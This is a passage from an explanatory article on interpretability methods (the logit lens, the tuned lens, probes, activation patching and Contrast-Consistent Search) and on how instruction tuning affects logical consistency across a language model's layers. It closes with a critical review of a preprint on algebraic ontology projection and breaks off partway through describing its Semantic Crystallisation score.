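# Logical consistency across the layers of language models, and what instruction tuning does to it

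## How do a model's layers build an answer, and what does instruction tuning change?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its answers are logically consistent when they can all be true together. A model that answers "yes" to both "Is Lima south of Quito?" and "Is Lima north of Quito?" is inconsistent. Most current language models are transformers, which compute an answer in a stack of layers. Anyone can check the finished answers for consistency, but researchers with access to a model's internals can also estimate what it would answer if the computation stopped partway through the layers. Some of these experiments find a correct or coherent answer in the middle layers and a worse one at the end.

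Developers usually train a model a second time so that it follows instructions, but the effect on its logical consistency is disputed. The training may make the model's reasoning more consistent, remove contradictions only from the output while leaving them inside the model, or occasionally create new ones. Evaluating these possibilities requires knowing what a layer does and what the second round of training contains.

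### From text to probabilities

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for inspecting models. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. These vectors then pass through the layers.

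Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). The attention block moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "it" can take in information from the vector at "Colosseum" a few words earlier. No position receives information from a later one. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, associates this block with transforming features and retrieving facts.

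Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, and the running total at a given position is the residual stream. Write h(0) for the token's starting vector, and a(k) and m(k) for the updates from the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer k. The state after layer ℓ is then

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)]

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, whatever it adds stays there unless a later layer removes it (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). A later layer can do this by adding the negative of what it finds. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that this happens. Some feed-forward neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads seem to cancel what is already at their own position. They cautioned that such deletion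 might happen only in some cases. An answer present in the middle layers is therefore not guaranteed to survive to the final layer.

After the last layer, the model normalises the state to a standard size and multiplies it by the output matrix W, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their scores. If d is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", then "yes" gets a share of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) of their combined probability. The model makes such a prediction at every position. To write a longer reply, the software appends the chosen token and runs the model again.

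### Reading an answer before the last layer

The simplest of the three instruments that matter here, the logit lens, dates from 2020. It takes the state at an intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the last one:

scores at layer ℓ = Norm(h(ℓ)) × W

The logit lens sets every remaining update in the sum above to zero. The normalisation belongs in the formula, although Barez and colleagues leave it out of theirs for simplicity. Without it, the size of the scores depends on the size of the residual stream at that layer, so probabilities from different layers are not comparable.

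Suppose a model is given this question: "All the coins in the box are silver. This coin is from the box. Is it silver?" The correct answer is yes. A researcher applies the logit lens at the final position, where the model should answer, and gets these (invented) figures.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "yes" minus score for "no" | +0.5 | +2.0 | −0.4 |
| Probability of "yes" against "no" | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

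The model outputs "no". Has it lost something between layer 20 and the end?

In many current models the final normalisation divides the state by its overall size and applies a fixed weight to each entry, which can stretch or shrink the gap between "yes" and "no" but cannot reverse it. For the sign to flip, the updates after layer 20 must therefore have pushed towards "no" by more than the earlier ones had pushed towards "yes". A fall from +2.0 to +0.3 would be much weaker evidence of a push towards "no", because part of it could come from a change of scale. Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, has a last step that squeezes every score s into 30 × tanh(s/30) (Gemma Team, *Gemma 2*, 2024). This keeps the tokens in the same order but narrows the gaps between their scores, so 32 and 30 become about 23.6 and 22.8. A lens that skips this step will give wider margins than the model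 produces.

The change is harder to interpret. The model may have worked out the syllogism by layer 20, and later layers then damaged the result. Or the state at layer 20 may have favoured "yes" for any question of this form, and later layers removed that bias without losing any reasoning. A researcher can check by also asking "Is it not silver?" If the lens shows +2.0 for that question too, the reading at layer 20 had nothing to do with the coin.

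A layer's number is also hard to interpret without knowing how many layers the model has. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) lists open-weight models from Alibaba with between 24 and 80 layers, so layer 20 is five-sixths of the way up the smallest model and a quarter of the way up the largest. Larger models do not always have more layers. The version with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) has 36 layers, while the one with 7 billion has 28.

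### Checks on the reading

When the logit lens gives a strange result, the lens should be doubted before the model, because it assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last layer, and they may not. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tested the lens on several open models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* and found that it often failed. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token. They also found a systematic bias. Averaged over a large body of text, the lens gave some tokens far more probability than the model's real output did. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the average outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068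 bits. These are older models, and the lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, so it needs to be checked on each new model.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a small correction for each layer:

scores at layer ℓ = Norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)) × W

The matrix A(ℓ) converts the layer's format into the one that the output matrix takes as input, and the vector b(ℓ) represents the average of the updates still to come from later layers. Belrose and colleagues left the model untouched and fitted only A and b, so that the resulting probabilities came as close as possible to those at the model's last layer, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens, and with less bias. In a causal test, they found the directions in the residual stream on which the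 lens depended most and erased them from the model's state. This tended to change the model's own output disproportionately too.

The tuned lens is trained to predict the last layer's answer, which is a problem for the coin question. Barez and colleagues warn that its predictions may come to resemble the final output and so obscure the steps in between. Suppose a model's late layers regularly shift answers to short logic questions towards "no". If the lens's training data contains enough such text, its correction at layer 20 can absorb that shift, and the lens will then show "no" at layer 20 already. So when a reversal appears under the logit lens but not under the tuned lens, either the logit lens decoded the middle layers incorrectly or the tuned lens has learned what the late layers do. A reversal that appears under both is less likely to be an artifact of either lens.

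Both lenses have a narrower view than one might like, because they translate every state into scores for tokens. A model could hold the information that a conclusion follows without that information favouring the token "yes" at that moment. A probe can look for it. The researcher collects states from one layer over many questions, labels each question (say, "follows" or "does not follow"), and fits a small classifier:

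predicted label = g(V h(ℓ) + c)

Here V and c are fitted to the labelled examples, and g turns the result into a probability for each label. If the probe does well on new questions, the information can be read from that layer. In the coin case, if a probe could still separate valid from invalid conclusions at the last layer, that would be evidence that the model had kept the information about validity, even though the score for "yes" had dropped.

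A successful probe can also mislead. It may have detected something that merely correlates with the label, such as the length of the question or the presence of "not". A sufficiently flexible classifier can also fit noise, so careful researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. Even if the probe finds the right information, the model may not use it, since it may be left over from earlier processing. The tuned lens has an advantage here because it is trained only on the model's own output, without correct answers from outside, so its training does not reward finding knowledge that the model lacks.

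Lenses and probes only read a model's internal states. To learn whether a state affects the output, a researcher has to change it and see what happens, which is called a causal intervention. A common form is activation patching, in which the model first runs on two similar prompts. Lincroft and colleagues use one about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands and one about the Colosseum. The model then runs on the Colosseum prompt again, and the researcher swaps in the state from one layer and position of the Eiffel Tower run. Without the swap, the model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Rome". With the layer-20 state from the word "Tower", it answers "Paris", so in that context this one state was enough to change the answer. The logit lens ranked "France" first for the same state and "Paris" only third, which shows that a lens reading can differ from the state's effect on the output.

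We could learn more about the coin example from the same experiment than from any reading. We would copy the layer-20 state into a run on a question whose correct answer is "no" and check whether the output moves towards "yes". A move towards "yes" would show that the state at layer 20 held information the model could use. If the output doesn't move that way, the relevant information may be at another layer or position, and the +2.0 may have had no effect on the answer.

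### Base models, instruct models and system prompts

A base model is the product of the first and by far the longest round of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text (18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5). It continues whatever text it gets. Given the coin question, it may answer, or it may write four more questions about coins, because plenty of text on the internet lists one question after another, as worksheets do.

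Instruction tuning, usually called supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model further on prompts paired with good responses. Most developers then add preference training, in which people or automatic graders judge one response better than another and training makes the better kind more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on stored pairs of responses. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score higher. Developers release the final model as the "instruct" or "chat" version.

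A study that compares a base model with its instruct version therefore tests the combined effect of all the changes made between the two, which rarely include only instruction tuning. Developers' reports show how extensive the other changes can be.

To instruction-tune Gemma 2, for example, the Gemma Team first fine-tuned the base models on English prompts, with responses mostly from a larger "teacher" model. They also trained the smaller model to match the teacher's probabilities on text the smaller model had generated. They then applied RLHF, using a reward model about ten times the size of the model being trained, and finally averaged models from different runs. They chose this recipe to improve helpfulness and reduce safety problems and hallucinations, and do not list consistency between answers as an aim. However, they kept examples that encourage hedging and refusal, and a habit of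 hedging could shift the scores for "yes" and "no" without changing how the model reasons.

The Qwen Team's recipe is more extensive, and parts of it bear directly on logic. Supervised fine-tuning used more than a million examples. For this stage, the team wrote or gathered 70,000 new logical reasoning queries, including true/false and multiple-choice questions, and filtered out data with wrong answers or flawed reasoning. DPO then used about 150,000 pairs covering logical reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each pair contrasted a response that passed the quality checks with one that failed. In the last stage, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model produced eight responses to each query, and a reward model scored them on criteria that included truthfulness and conciseness.

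If a Qwen2.5 instruct model contradicts itself less often than its base model, the cause might be training to answer questions at all, training on logic problems, the DPO pairs, or the reward for truthfulness. Telling these causes apart would require comparing checkpoints saved after each training stage.

The Qwen Team used earlier instruct models to filter the pre-training data for Qwen2.5 and to write part of it, especially in mathematics, code and factual knowledge. The Qwen2.5 base models were therefore trained partly on the output of instruct models, so comparing them with their instruct versions may understate what instruction tuning does. In Gemma 2, the training method differs between sizes. The versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters were trained to match a larger model's probabilities for each next token, while the 27-billion version was trained on the text itself, so a difference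 between the 9B and the 27B is not necessarily an effect of size.

Layer-wise comparisons can also go wrong if a tool fitted to the base model misreads the instruct model. Belrose and colleagues tested this by applying LLaMA 13B's tuned lens to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and comparing it with a lens fitted directly to Vicuna. LLaMA's lens did worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte on text like LLaMA's training data, and they found no significant difference on a set of assistant conversations. Fine-tuning had apparently left the format of the middle layers mostly unchanged. But this is only one pair of models from 2023, and the result may not hold for a training recipe like Qwen2.5's.

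An instruct model also receives its input in a special layout. Marker tokens show where each turn begins and ends, and many models have a slot before the user's first message for a system prompt, a text that sets the model's role or rules (for example, "You are a careful logician"). If a researcher gives the instruct model this layout and the base model plain text, the inputs differ as well as the models.

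Model families handle system prompts differently. The Qwen Team wrote hundreds of general system prompts for post-training and reports that performance then varied less from one system prompt to another. Gemma 2 has no system role. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* allows only two roles, user and model, and tells developers to put system-level instructions in the first user turn. In the discussion *tokenizer chat_template has no role system*, a member of the Gemma team explained that they had left system instructions out to simplify their own pipeline, and thought the choice neither better nor worse. If an experiment adds the system prompt "Do not contradict yourself", Qwen2.5 therefore receives it in a role it had a good deal of training on, while Gemma 2 receives it as a few extra words at the start of the user's message.

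## How is logical consistency measured?

Researchers use the word "consistency" for several different measurements, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) applies it to the distance between the vectors of paraphrases, how often paraphrases get the same top answer, the spread in accuracy between prompts, and whether an answer changes when the input is negated.

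Logical consistency is distinct from invariance, layer agreement and accuracy. Logical consistency is whether a model's answers to related questions can all be true together. Invariance is whether the answer stays the same when a question is reworded without changing the correct answer. Layer agreement is whether the answer read from an intermediate layer matches the answer at the last layer. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Here are two invented models answering four questions.

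| Question | Correct | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a whale a fish? | no | yes | no |
| Are whales a kind of fish? | no | yes | no |
| Is it false that a whale is a fish? | yes | no | no |
| Is a whale a mammal? | yes | no | yes |

Model A gets all four answers wrong, but they are consistent with whales being fish and not mammals. Model B gets three of the four right but contradicts itself, because it denies that a whale is a fish and also denies that this claim is false. B still passes a test of invariance because it gives the same answer to the first two questions. The table does not show layer agreement. If the logit lens at layer 20 gave the same four answers as B's last layer, agreement between the two layers would be perfect, but the answers at layer 20 would contain the same contradiction.

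These quantities are partly dependent on one another. A model that answers every question correctly must also be consistent, because facts do not contradict one another. If two wordings of a question mean exactly the same thing and only one answer can be right, giving them different answers is both a contradiction and a failure of invariance.

Two older test sets recur in this literature. One is ParaRel, introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021). It contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, and the patterns for each relation paraphrase one another ("Seinfeld originally aired on …", "Seinfeld premiered on …"). The paper measures invariance, which is how often a model completes two such patterns with the same word. A baseline that always gave the relation's most common answer scored 100% on this measure with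 an accuracy of 23.1%.

*BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) alters the inputs of existing datasets to make 19 test cases, which cover paraphrase, negation and three other logical properties, including transitivity. To show why accuracy is not enough, it gives the example of a model that gets eight of ten items right, and eight of their ten altered versions right, but makes its mistakes on different items, so four of the ten pairs are inconsistent.

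Some scores combine these quantities. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) counts a group of five related questions as consistent only if the model answers all five correctly, so Model A above would fail. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (2024) uses "internal consistency" to mean a form of layer agreement.

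### Four rules and what they require

Logical consistency can be tested without knowing the right answers, as long as the relation between the questions is known. P(A) denotes the probability a model gives to statement A being true, for instance the share of "yes" against "no".

| Relation | With yes/no answers | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The model affirms exactly one of A and not-A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
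| Implication: B follows from A | It does not affirm A and deny B | P(B) ≥ P(A) |
| Transitivity: C follows from A and B together | It does not affirm A and B and deny C | P(C) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Mutual exclusion: A and B cannot both be true | It does not affirm both | P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1 |

The rule for transitivity is the least obvious. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "a robin is a bird" and 0.9 to "every bird is an animal". Each premise then has a 0.1 probability of being false, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the probability that both are true is at least 0.8. If both are true, a robin is an animal, so coherence requires a probability of at least 0.8 for "a robin is an animal". An answer of 0.5 falls 0.3 below this bound. An answer of 0.95 satisfies it, since robins could be animals even if some other bird were not.

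The two columns of the table can give different results. A model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to each premise and 0.4 to the conclusion is coherent, because the lower bound for the conclusion is only 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same probabilities become the answers yes, yes and no, which is a contradiction. An experiment that records only the more likely answer will count this as a failure.

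A more serious weakness is that a model can satisfy the rules without committing to anything. If it answers 0.5 to every question, it passes all four tests. Jang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting a transitive case only if the model correctly answered both of the items it is built from. But then each model is tested on different cases, which makes it harder to compare a weak model with a strong one.

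Other logical relations can be tested in the same way. For example, contradiction is symmetric, so if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) reports that when a classifier built on BERT, an early transformer, labelled two sentences as a contradiction, it gave them an inconsistent label about 60% of the time when their order was reversed.

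### Scoring predictions against constraints

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, applied rules like these directly to next-token predictions. The approach suits base models, which may not answer questions. Each prediction becomes a proposition, such as that "dog" is a valid way to continue "A golden retriever is a". A logical formula then links the propositions, for example that if "dog" is valid here, "mammal" should be valid too.

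A raw next-token probability is a poor measure of validity because many acceptable words may share the total probability. Richardson and colleagues therefore add an amount to each token's log-odds that grows with the number of plausible alternatives, measured by the entropy of the most likely tokens. In their worked example, a small model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an". They report an adjusted value of 0.58, but their formula gives about 0.23 with the entropy they state.

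They then compute the probability that the whole formula holds, treating the propositions as independent. An implication fails only if A is true and B is false, so its probability is 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B)). To allow for formulas that are easy to satisfy by chance, they compare the result with a baseline in which every proposition has a probability of 0.5. The baseline is 0.75 for implication, 0.875 for transitivity and 0.5 for the rules on negation and exclusion, which require exactly one of two propositions to hold. They report two scores:

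constraint accuracy = share of examples where the model's probability for the formula is above the baseline

ρ = (model's probability − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The consistency score ρ is 1 when the formula is certain to hold, 0 at the baseline, and negative below it. In the robin example, the probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give the formula a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.595 and a ρ of −2.24.

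These scores do not test coherence as the table above defines it. If the model gives 0.82 to "a robin is an animal", it satisfies the bound of 0.8, but the example still counts as a failure because the formula's probability, 0.854, is calculated without accounting for the connection between premises and conclusion. An incoherent model can also pass. A model that gives 0.2 to "dog" and 0 to "mammal" breaks the rule P(B) ≥ P(A), but it passes the implication test because its score of 0.8 exceeds the required 0.75.

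Richardson and colleagues tested twelve pre-trained models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They generated the examples from two databases of facts, filtered them with another language model, and kept those where the word under test is a single token. That left 307 to 975 examples per subset, depending on the model family. Two human annotators checked 50 generated examples per subset, and each accepted at least 88% of those that had passed the filter. The table gives constraint accuracy, in per cent, for the smallest and largest model in each family.

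| Model | Transitivity | Forward implication | Negation | Exclusion (categories) | Exclusion (places) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 81.0 | 79.7 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4 | 45.2 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.7 | 68.7 | 23.1 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 50.0 | 22.7 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 76.4 | 82.8 | 17.2 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.4 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 65.9 | 12.6 |

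Every model does badly on negation under all three of the probability adjustments that Richardson and colleagues tried. The result on places depends more on the adjustment. Gemma 3 12B scores 23.8% with one and 44.4% or 59.4% with the other two. The formula is also stricter than mutual exclusion. If neither "France" nor "Germany" is a likely continuation of "Paris is in", the model fails even though its predictions don't contradict each other.

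Surprisingly, larger models tend to score lower in the first two columns in all three families. Richardson and colleagues caution that this does not show that larger models reason worse overall. They suggest that larger models may distribute probability differently over related predictions, which can lower consistency under one constraint while other aspects of robustness improve.

Their examples support that caution. For "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of", the smallest Gemma gives adjusted probabilities of 0.07 to "flea" and 0.78 to "insect". The 12B model gives 0.83 to "flea" and 0.03 to "insect", and its ρ is −2.21, compared with 0.94 for the smallest model. But the animal is a flea, and the larger model seems to identify it correctly. Because both words compete for the same slot, a model that gives more probability to the precise word has less left for the general one. The adjustment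 cannot correct for this, because it adds the same amount to the log-odds of both. Asking "Is it an insect?" would be a fairer test of whether the model's answers follow the implication.

Low confidence in the premise also raises the small models' scores somewhat, because an implication holds whenever its premise is false. Richardson and colleagues rescored the data with a formula that requires all the true statements in an example to hold. On forward implication, the smallest and largest Gemma models score 39.5% and 40.7%, and the two Qwen3 models 51.6% and 53.3%, so scores no longer decline with size in either family. They still decline in Llama, from 60.8% to 43.9%, so low confidence in the premise does not fully explain the effect.

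### Using a constraint inside a layer

Researchers can test a layer against a logical rule, just as they test an answer, if a tool such as the logit lens converts the layer's state into probabilities. In the earlier coin example, if layer 20 gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 for both "Is it silver?" and "Is it not silver?", the two add up to 1.76 instead of 1, so the layer fails the negation test by 0.76.

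Researchers can also use the rule to find the probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) did this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method meant to find what a model represents as true without using its outputs or any labelled answers. They reasoned that truth obeys logical rules that few other features of a text obey, so a probe whose readings follow those rules might be detecting truth.

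CCS starts by answering each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts, and the researcher takes its internal state for each. The two states differ in an uninteresting way, since one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To reduce this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and do the same for "No". They then fit a linear probe that converts each state into a probability that the text is true. Call these p(yes) and p(no). Training minimises the average over all questions of

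loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is the negation rule, and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that gave every text 0.5 would satisfy this rule, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. With 0.9 for both texts, the loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. With 0.5 for both, it is 0.25, and with 0.95 and 0.05 it is 0.0025. Swapping 0.95 and 0.05 leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues calculated the probe's accuracy both ways and took the higher figure.

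CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2% across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. The averages exclude a sixth model, T0, which had been trained on most of the datasets. For two models, T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS worked better on states from the middle of the network than from the end. Both have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder's states but rose slightly on the encoder's, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

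This is an early sign that a model can keep a correct answer in its earlier layers and lose it later. But Burns and colleagues note that the models behaved much the same when the added questions had correct answers, so the unusual format alone may have caused the loss, not the wrong answers.

Later work undermined the claim that the logical rule identifies truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve a perfect CCS loss by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. A probe that gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd, satisfies the negation rule exactly and is always fully confident. The proof shows only that such a probe exists. A linear probe may be unable to express it, and training may not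 find it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They took movie reviews, which CCS can normally sort into positive and negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many CCS runs sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, and CCS learned to predict that opinion. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed a similar pattern, but the result was comparably clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

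The loss also doesn't seem to account for much of the method's success. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler procedure that takes the difference between the two states for each question and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. It reached 70.1% without using a consistency rule. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that both methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to CCS's implicit assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No".

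If a CCS probe trained at the last layer does worse than one trained in the middle, the last layer may have lost the answer, or it may still hold the answer while some other feature has become more prominent. Training probes on labelled answers at both layers would help to separate these explanations. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, such probes reached 83.7% accuracy, over 12 points more than CCS, so the models' states held considerable information about the right answers that CCS had missed.

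## What does the algebraic projection study show about the last layers?

*Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over 𝔽₂* (Miyashita, 2026), the preprint that named late-layer collapse, also trains a classifier on labelled examples. Miyashita translated the internal states of small models into strings of bits and tested at each layer whether facts such as "an eagle is a bird" could be read from them. The preprint reports that accuracy falls in the last layers in 7 of 10 conditions, and that only an instruction-tuned model with a structured system prompt avoids the fall. If this is right, it is direct evidence that tuning and prompts stabilise what a model computes. But the test has only 15 items, and some of the claims do not match the preprint's tables.

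### From internal states to bits

Miyashita used base and instruct versions of Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), along with mpnet, a sentence encoder. A sentence encoder doesn't generate text; it turns a sentence into a vector, which can be used to search for similar sentences. Running these five models with and without the system prompt gives the ten conditions.

For each concept, the model processes a short string about it. The states of the string's tokens at a given layer are averaged into a single vector h, such as the vector for "eagle" at layer 14. The system prompt comes before the string and can influence these states through attention, but the average excludes the prompt's own tokens. The prompt begins "You are an expert tax", and the last word looks like a fragment of "taxonomist" or "taxonomy". The rest is an instruction to focus on is-a and has-a relations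 and suppress colloquial or metaphorical senses.

A small network, the projection, then converts h into bits:

z = σ(4 × W₂ × tanh(W₁h − θ))

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the thresholds θ. The function σ maps each entry of the result to a value between 0 and 1, and the factor of 4 pushes most entries towards one end or the other. For the test, entries above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0. Every concept gets 2,048 bits, which Miyashita chose to match the width of Gemma-2. However, *Gemma 2* gives a width of 2,304 for this model size, so at least the description contains a slip.

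The preprint implies, but does not state, that each layer gets its own projection. This matters because a projection reused across layers could fail for the same reason as the logit lens, a difference in format between layers.

The training data consist of 42 relations among 33 concepts, mostly insects, other animals and minerals. Of these relations, 15 are is-a ("a beetle is an insect"), 12 are has-a ("an insect has legs") and 15 are is-not ("a beetle is not an ocean"). Training pushes the bits of related concepts to overlap and those of unrelated concepts to differ. It also applies the Liskov substitution principle, a programming rule that whatever holds for a type must hold for its subtypes. For example, if insects have legs, "beetle" should have the bits that "insect" and "legs" share.

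For Qwen2.5, the projection has about 7.3 million trainable parameters. In a space of 1,536 dimensions, a network this large can assign almost any bits to 33 vectors, even meaningless ones. A good fit to the 42 training relations is therefore no evidence about the language model, and the evidence has to come from the projection's accuracy on new pairs. A useful control would be its accuracy on a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing. Miyashita ran the method on such models to calibrate another metric, but does not report the projection's accuracy on the test pairs for them.

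Miyashita also gives a theoretical reason to expect the method to work, but the argument fails. It is that a linear map from the model's states to 𝔽₂, the arithmetic of 0 and 1 in which 1 + 1 = 0, would preserve any logical structure in the states. But tanh and σ make the network non-linear, and no useful linear map to 𝔽₂ exists in any case. Any vector x is the sum of two copies of x/2, so a map φ that preserved addition would give φ(x) = φ(x/2) + φ(x/2). In 𝔽₂ anything added to itself is 0, so φ would send every state to a string of zeros. The projection may still have found real structure, but only the test results can show whether it did.

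### Which way does "is a" point?

Each bit is supposed to stand for a feature. Miyashita holds that specific concepts have more 1s than general ones, because a beetle has all the features of an insect and some of its own. With four bits, for example, Insect could be 1110 and Beetle 1111. The operation ⊙ keeps a 1 only where both strings have a 1.

The preprint defines "A is a B" as a ⊙ b = a. The test, however, uses a score:

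Inclusion(A, B) = (number of 1s in a ⊙ b) / (number of 1s in b)

A pair needs a score of at least 0.7 to count as an is-a relation.

| | "A beetle is an insect" | "An insect is a beetle" |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: a ⊙ b = a | 1111 ⊙ 1110 = 1110, which is not Beetle: false | 1110 ⊙ 1111 = 1110, which is Insect: true |
| Score: at least 0.7 | 3/3 = 1: true | 3/4 = 0.75: true |

The definition wrongly implies that insects are beetles and that beetles are not insects. The score favours the correct direction, but at a cut-off of 0.7 the wrong one also passes. A pair must also meet a condition on Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. The preprint gives a threshold of 0.1 but doesn't explain the rule. Hamming distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish "beetles are insects" from "insects are beetles".

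The mismatch seems to come from a correction in the errata, dated 14 May, in *Algebraic Ontology*, a post in which Miyashita's company, Mgnite, announced the preprint. The correction changed the score's denominator from the number of 1s in a, which agrees with the definition, to the number of 1s in b, which agrees with the idea that specific concepts carry more bits. But the definition stayed the same, and so did the training term for is-a relations, which penalises any bit that "beetle" has and "insect" lacks.

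Another training term pushes general concepts to have fewer bits than specific ones. The two terms conflict, because if "insect" has all the bits of "beetle", it has at least as many. If the code follows the printed formulas, training cannot fully satisfy both, and an easy compromise is to give both concepts nearly the same string. The score would then measure how similar two concepts are, regardless of direction. Miyashita justifies the method by arguing that distance measures are symmetric, so they cannot express that eagles are birds but birds are not eagles. A few reversed test items, such as "a bird is an eagle", would have shown whether the projection can express this, but the test set has none.

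The 0.7 cut-off also weakens the link to logic because it does not guarantee transitivity, which would follow if all of one string's 1s had to appear in the other. Suppose B and C each have ten 1s, A shares seven of B's, and B shares seven of C's. A may then share only four of C's, so the test accepts "A is a B" and "B is a C" but rejects "A is a C". The preprint calls its subject logical consistency, but it reports the accuracy of single facts and does not check whether the facts read from one layer contradict one another.

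### Fifteen pairs

Of the 15 test pairs, nine are true and six are false. The true pairs are robin and bird, eagle and bird, sparrow and bird, salmon and fish, fish and animal, person and animal, oak and tree, copper and metal, and marble and rock. The false pairs are robin and mineral, eagle and rock, oak and animal, copper and insect, sparrow and metal, and person and mineral. Each pair is worth 6.67 percentage points, so always answering "yes" would score 60% and always answering "no" would score 40%.

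The 15 test pairs are new, but eight of them end in a concept from the training set (animal, rock, mineral or insect), although Miyashita states that all the test concepts come from outside the training vocabulary. Most of the false pairs are also far-fetched. Answering "yes" whenever both things are living or both are non-living gets 14 of the 15 right (93.33%), which matches the study's best result. The only mistake is calling an oak an animal.

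The best condition, Gemma-2 instruct with the prompt, made a different mistake at the last layer, on "an oak is a tree", so it did not simply follow this rule. But a method could reach 93% on these pairs by sorting concepts into two groups, without representing any hierarchy. Miyashita compares this figure with the accuracies below 80% that Burns and colleagues reported for CCS, but the comparison is not meaningful because CCS used no labelled examples and its datasets were far more varied.

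The errata also show how sensitive the results are to details of the analysis. Mgnite lists the corrected score, fixes to how the software split words into tokens, and an increase in the test set from 11 pairs to 15. After these changes, accuracy for mpnet with the prompt rose from 45.45% (5 of 11 pairs) to 86.67% (13 of 15). The four added pairs can account for at most four of the eight extra correct answers, so at least four of the original 11 pairs went from wrong to right.

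### The Semantic Crystallisation score

To choose a layer without looking at the test pairs, Miyashita introduces a metric called Semantic Crystallisation (SC). It starts from the loss at layer L, which measures how badly the bits violate the training constraints, and divides it by the square of the share of bits that are 1. The result is q(L). Doing the same with randomly initialised models of the same design gives an average μ and a variance s², and then

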